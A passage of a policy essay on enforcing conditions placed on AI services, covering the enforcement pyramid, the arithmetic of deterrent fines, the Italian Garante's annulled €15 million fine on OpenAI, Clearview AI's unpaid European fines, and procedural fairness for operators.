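*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument for moving through these steps in order. It describes a pyramid of responses. Regulators do most of their work at the base, through advice and persuasion. The higher levels are warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

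Ayres and Braithwaite argue that many companies comply because they want to obey the law or protect their reputation, and that punishing them first makes willing companies resentful. Persuasion also saves the regulator money, which it can spend on the companies that resist. But persuasion works on those companies only if they believe the regulator can and will impose harsher penalties. A regulator whose only options are a polite letter and a shutdown, which is roughly Commerce's position with Anthropic, cannot credibly threaten to escalate over small breaches.

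Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that escalating step by step is wrong where a breach could be catastrophic. If the hypothetical chatbot started helping users make a biological weapon, a warning letter would be too weak a first response. This objection limits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument more than it refutes it, because they treat the bottom of the pyramid only as the normal starting point. An order can address the problem by listing in advance the breaches that lead straight to a partial restriction or a suspension.

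A mild first response also gives operators an incentive to break the rules once. If a breach earns €200,000 a day and the regulator always starts with a notice that allows 30 days to correct, the operator can earn €6 million before it faces any penalty. The regulator could reduce this incentive by demanding the profit back along with the correction. Companies also deal with several regulators and may not understand what one of them means by a particular response. And two operators that commit the same breach may pay very different amounts because one was more polite, which is hard to defend if the breach harmed people.

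For most broken conditions, the enforcement pyramid still seems the right default if the authority has a workable middle step. For AI systems, the most promising middle step is partial restriction. For example, a regulator could switch off a chatbot's code-writing until it passes a new test. This would protect the public and cost the company money every day without affecting most users.

### How large a fine has to be

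Suppose an operator saves or earns €200,000 a day by breaking a condition, and keeps it up for 90 days. Its gain is €18 million. A fine of €15 million would not cancel that gain even if the authority always caught the breach. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine costs the operator only €7.5 million in expectation, which it earns back in 38 days. To deter a company that looks only at the money, the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it must be larger than the gain:

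fine > €18 million / 0.5 = €36 million

Any other reason why the operator might not pay in full raises the figure.

| Assumptions | Fine that cancels a gain of €18 million |
|---|---|
| Detection certain, full payment | €18 million |
| Detection 90% likely, full payment | €20 million |
| Detection 50% likely, full payment | €36 million |
| Detection 50% likely, 60% chance that the fine survives in court | €60 million |
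| Detection 50% likely, operator may settle for half | €72 million |

The last two rows are plausible. PPC Land, citing Alliance Risk, reports that about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018, or nearly 40%, has been annulled or is being contested. Some of the contested fines will stand, so a 60% chance that a fine survives is pessimistic. The option to settle for half comes from Italian law, under which OpenAI could have ended its case within 60 days by paying €7.5 million.

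Legal limits may rule out a deterrent fine. The Garante put OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023 at about €948 million, so the GDPR's maximum of 4% came to roughly €38 million. That would just cover the €36 million in the example, but not €60 million or €72 million. An authority in that position can do more by improving detection. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% cuts the fine needed to deter a breach by €16 million.

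A daily penalty deters an operator only if it exceeds what the operator gains each day by disobeying. Under a penalty like the €100,000 a day that the Dutch court set for xAI, the operator in this example would still be €100,000 better off for each day it disobeyed, and the €10 million cap would end the penalty after 100 days. Taking the whole service offline would cost the operator more per day. If the service earns €1 million a day, a 36-day suspension costs as much as the €36 million fine, though the authority is less likely to impose the suspension.

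The arithmetic leaves out the customers an operator may lose when a breach becomes public, and employees who refuse to take part in one. It also assumes that the operator knows how likely it is to be caught. An operator that overestimates this risk will comply under a smaller penalty, so an authority has some reason not to reveal how rarely it checks.

### The Italian fine on OpenAI

On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI that it had decided on 2 November. Only part of the fine was for breaking a condition of ChatGPT's return.

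| Infringement | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training, inadequate information for users and non-users, no age checks | From ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | €9 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of a data breach | March 2023 | €0.32 million |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign (point 9 of the order) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

OpenAI was fined for breaking one of the nine conditions, and that breach accounted for 38% of the €15 million. Another €9 million was for matters that overlap with points 1, 5 and 7, but the Garante was punishing OpenAI for the situation before the suspension. It counted the new privacy notice and the age gate in OpenAI's favour. Treating the whole €15 million as a penalty for broken return conditions would therefore overstate that penalty by more than €9 million.

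The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run the missing campaign on a larger scale, for six months on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan, 45 days after approval to start, and 60 days after the campaign ended to report what it had done. These terms clarified much of what was vague in point 9, but they came a year and a half after the original deadline. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" at the time, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*.

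OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Rome court (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. It annulled the Garante's whole decision without examining the other nine grounds. The Irish data protection authority had become the lead authority on 15 February 2024, when it formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The judge held that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have passed them to Ireland after that recognition.

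The Garante had tried to avoid this result by keeping the finished infringements and sending the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a case can move to another authority at any time until an authority makes its final decision. She added that if competence depended on whether an infringement had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew who was allowed to decide them.

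In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the court showed why Italy had lost its power but not how Ireland could have gained power over conduct that ended before any Irish establishment existed. If Ireland did not gain that power, nobody may be able to punish the conduct. They give the example of DeepSeek. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it, which they can do separately because it has no establishment in the EU. If it set one up a month before the first fine, every pending case could collapse. The law firm Advant Nctm is less worried and expects the Irish authority to consider the merits.

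Christakis and Monga have the stronger case on point 9. OpenAI failed to agree with an Italian authority on a campaign for an Italian audience under an Italian order, and it is hard to imagine the Irish authority fining the company for that. But the law is unsettled, and the ruling came from a single judge at first instance. In June, PPC Land wrote that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. It is unclear whether it did.

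Authorities should usually take a simpler course and punish a broken condition quickly and on its own, without waiting for the investigation that led to the suspension. OpenAI missed the deadline for point 9 on 15 May 2023, nine months before the Irish recognition. The breach was easy to prove, but the Garante did not notify OpenAI of the alleged infringements until 26 January 2024, together with the more difficult questions about training data. A separate decision on point 9 in the summer of 2023 would have survived the Rome court's reasoning.

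Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the European record in its subtitle as one fine and no survivors, which overlooks the Garante's €5 million fine on Luka. The article concedes that the 2023 suspension worked. The suspension got the Garante most of what it wanted in a month, while the fine the article counts had produced nothing nearly three years later.

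### Clearview AI and the limits of fines

OpenAI wanted to do business in Italy, but an authority can do little when the operator doesn't care about the market, as the case of the American company Clearview AI shows. Clearview collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting their residents' data and delete what it had.

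The French case followed the steps of the pyramid almost exactly. The authority, the CNIL, sent a formal notice in late 2021 that gave Clearview two months to comply. Clearview did not reply. In October 2022 the CNIL imposed the fine and gave the company another two months, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In May 2023 it announced a charge of €5.2 million, or 52 days' worth, because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. The Dutch authority added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if Clearview still did not comply.

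Clearview maintains that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It is not publicly known to have paid any of these fines. In Britain it instead challenged its £7.5 million fine, which a tribunal overturned in 2023. In 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on the main point of jurisdiction.

Each step up the pyramid failed because Clearview had nothing in Europe for the authorities to seize, so the Dutch authority began investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Authorities can also penalize users within their reach, as Sweden's did in 2021 when it fined the police for using Clearview unlawfully. For a chatbot with no local office, the equivalent would be ordering app stores or internet providers to block it, which would reduce its users even if the operator ignored the authorities.

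### Second suspensions

None of the six cases in the opening table involved a second suspension for a broken condition. Italy responded to its complaints about ChatGPT and Replika with fines and orders. Indonesia, which had threatened most openly to block Grok again, is not publicly known to have done so. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, so California had nothing to suspend. Commerce had not restored its controls on Anthropic's models by early December 2026. There may be examples elsewhere, since six cases are few and ministries can block a service without publishing the order.

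The Garante found that the operator in Italy had not kept its promises, but it probably did not suspend the service again because it considered that sanction too heavy for the breach. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and few of them would have understood losing it over missing radio messages. Elsewhere, the absence of second suspensions could mean that operators mostly keep their promises.

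Authorities have suspended other online services again after restoring them. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator blocked the video app TikTok in October 2020 and lifted the block ten days later, after the company promised to moderate its content. In July 2021 it blocked the app again, complaining that it still carried inappropriate content. A block takes a regulator little effort, and Pakistan's regulator was willing to annoy millions of users. The blocks did not obviously produce lasting compliance, since the regulator judged that the company had broken the promise that ended the first one.

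### What the operator can fairly ask for

An operator accused of a breach needs to know which condition it allegedly broke, in which version of the system, on what dates and on what evidence. OpenAI received formal notice of the alleged infringements, had six weeks to file a written defence and then got a hearing. Anthropic says it got ninety minutes and no details in June. Neither timetable suits every breach. A regulator could allow ten working days for a missing report and 24 hours for a jailbreak that it rates critical.

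The time allowed for a correction should depend on the work involved. An operator can restore an old classifier setting in an hour but may need weeks to train a new classifier. If the fault is dangerous, the authority can restrict the affected function to protect the public while the operator fixes it.

Sharing the evidence is more awkward. The tester has to withhold some prompts, but an operator that sees none cannot check whether the tester made a mistake. The regulator could give the operator a random half of the prompts and give the full set to an expert whom both sides accept. If the operator's correction works only on the prompts the operator received, the expert will notice.

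In Rome, OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the order to run the campaign while the court decided. The judge also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. A guarantee works well for fines, because the company keeps its cash and the authority can still collect if it wins, but it would not suit a safety measure. If the regulator has switched off code-writing because the chatbot helps attackers, an appeal should not automatically switch it back on. The operator should be able to ask a judge to do so within days, and to claim compensation if the regulator turns out to have acted without evidence.
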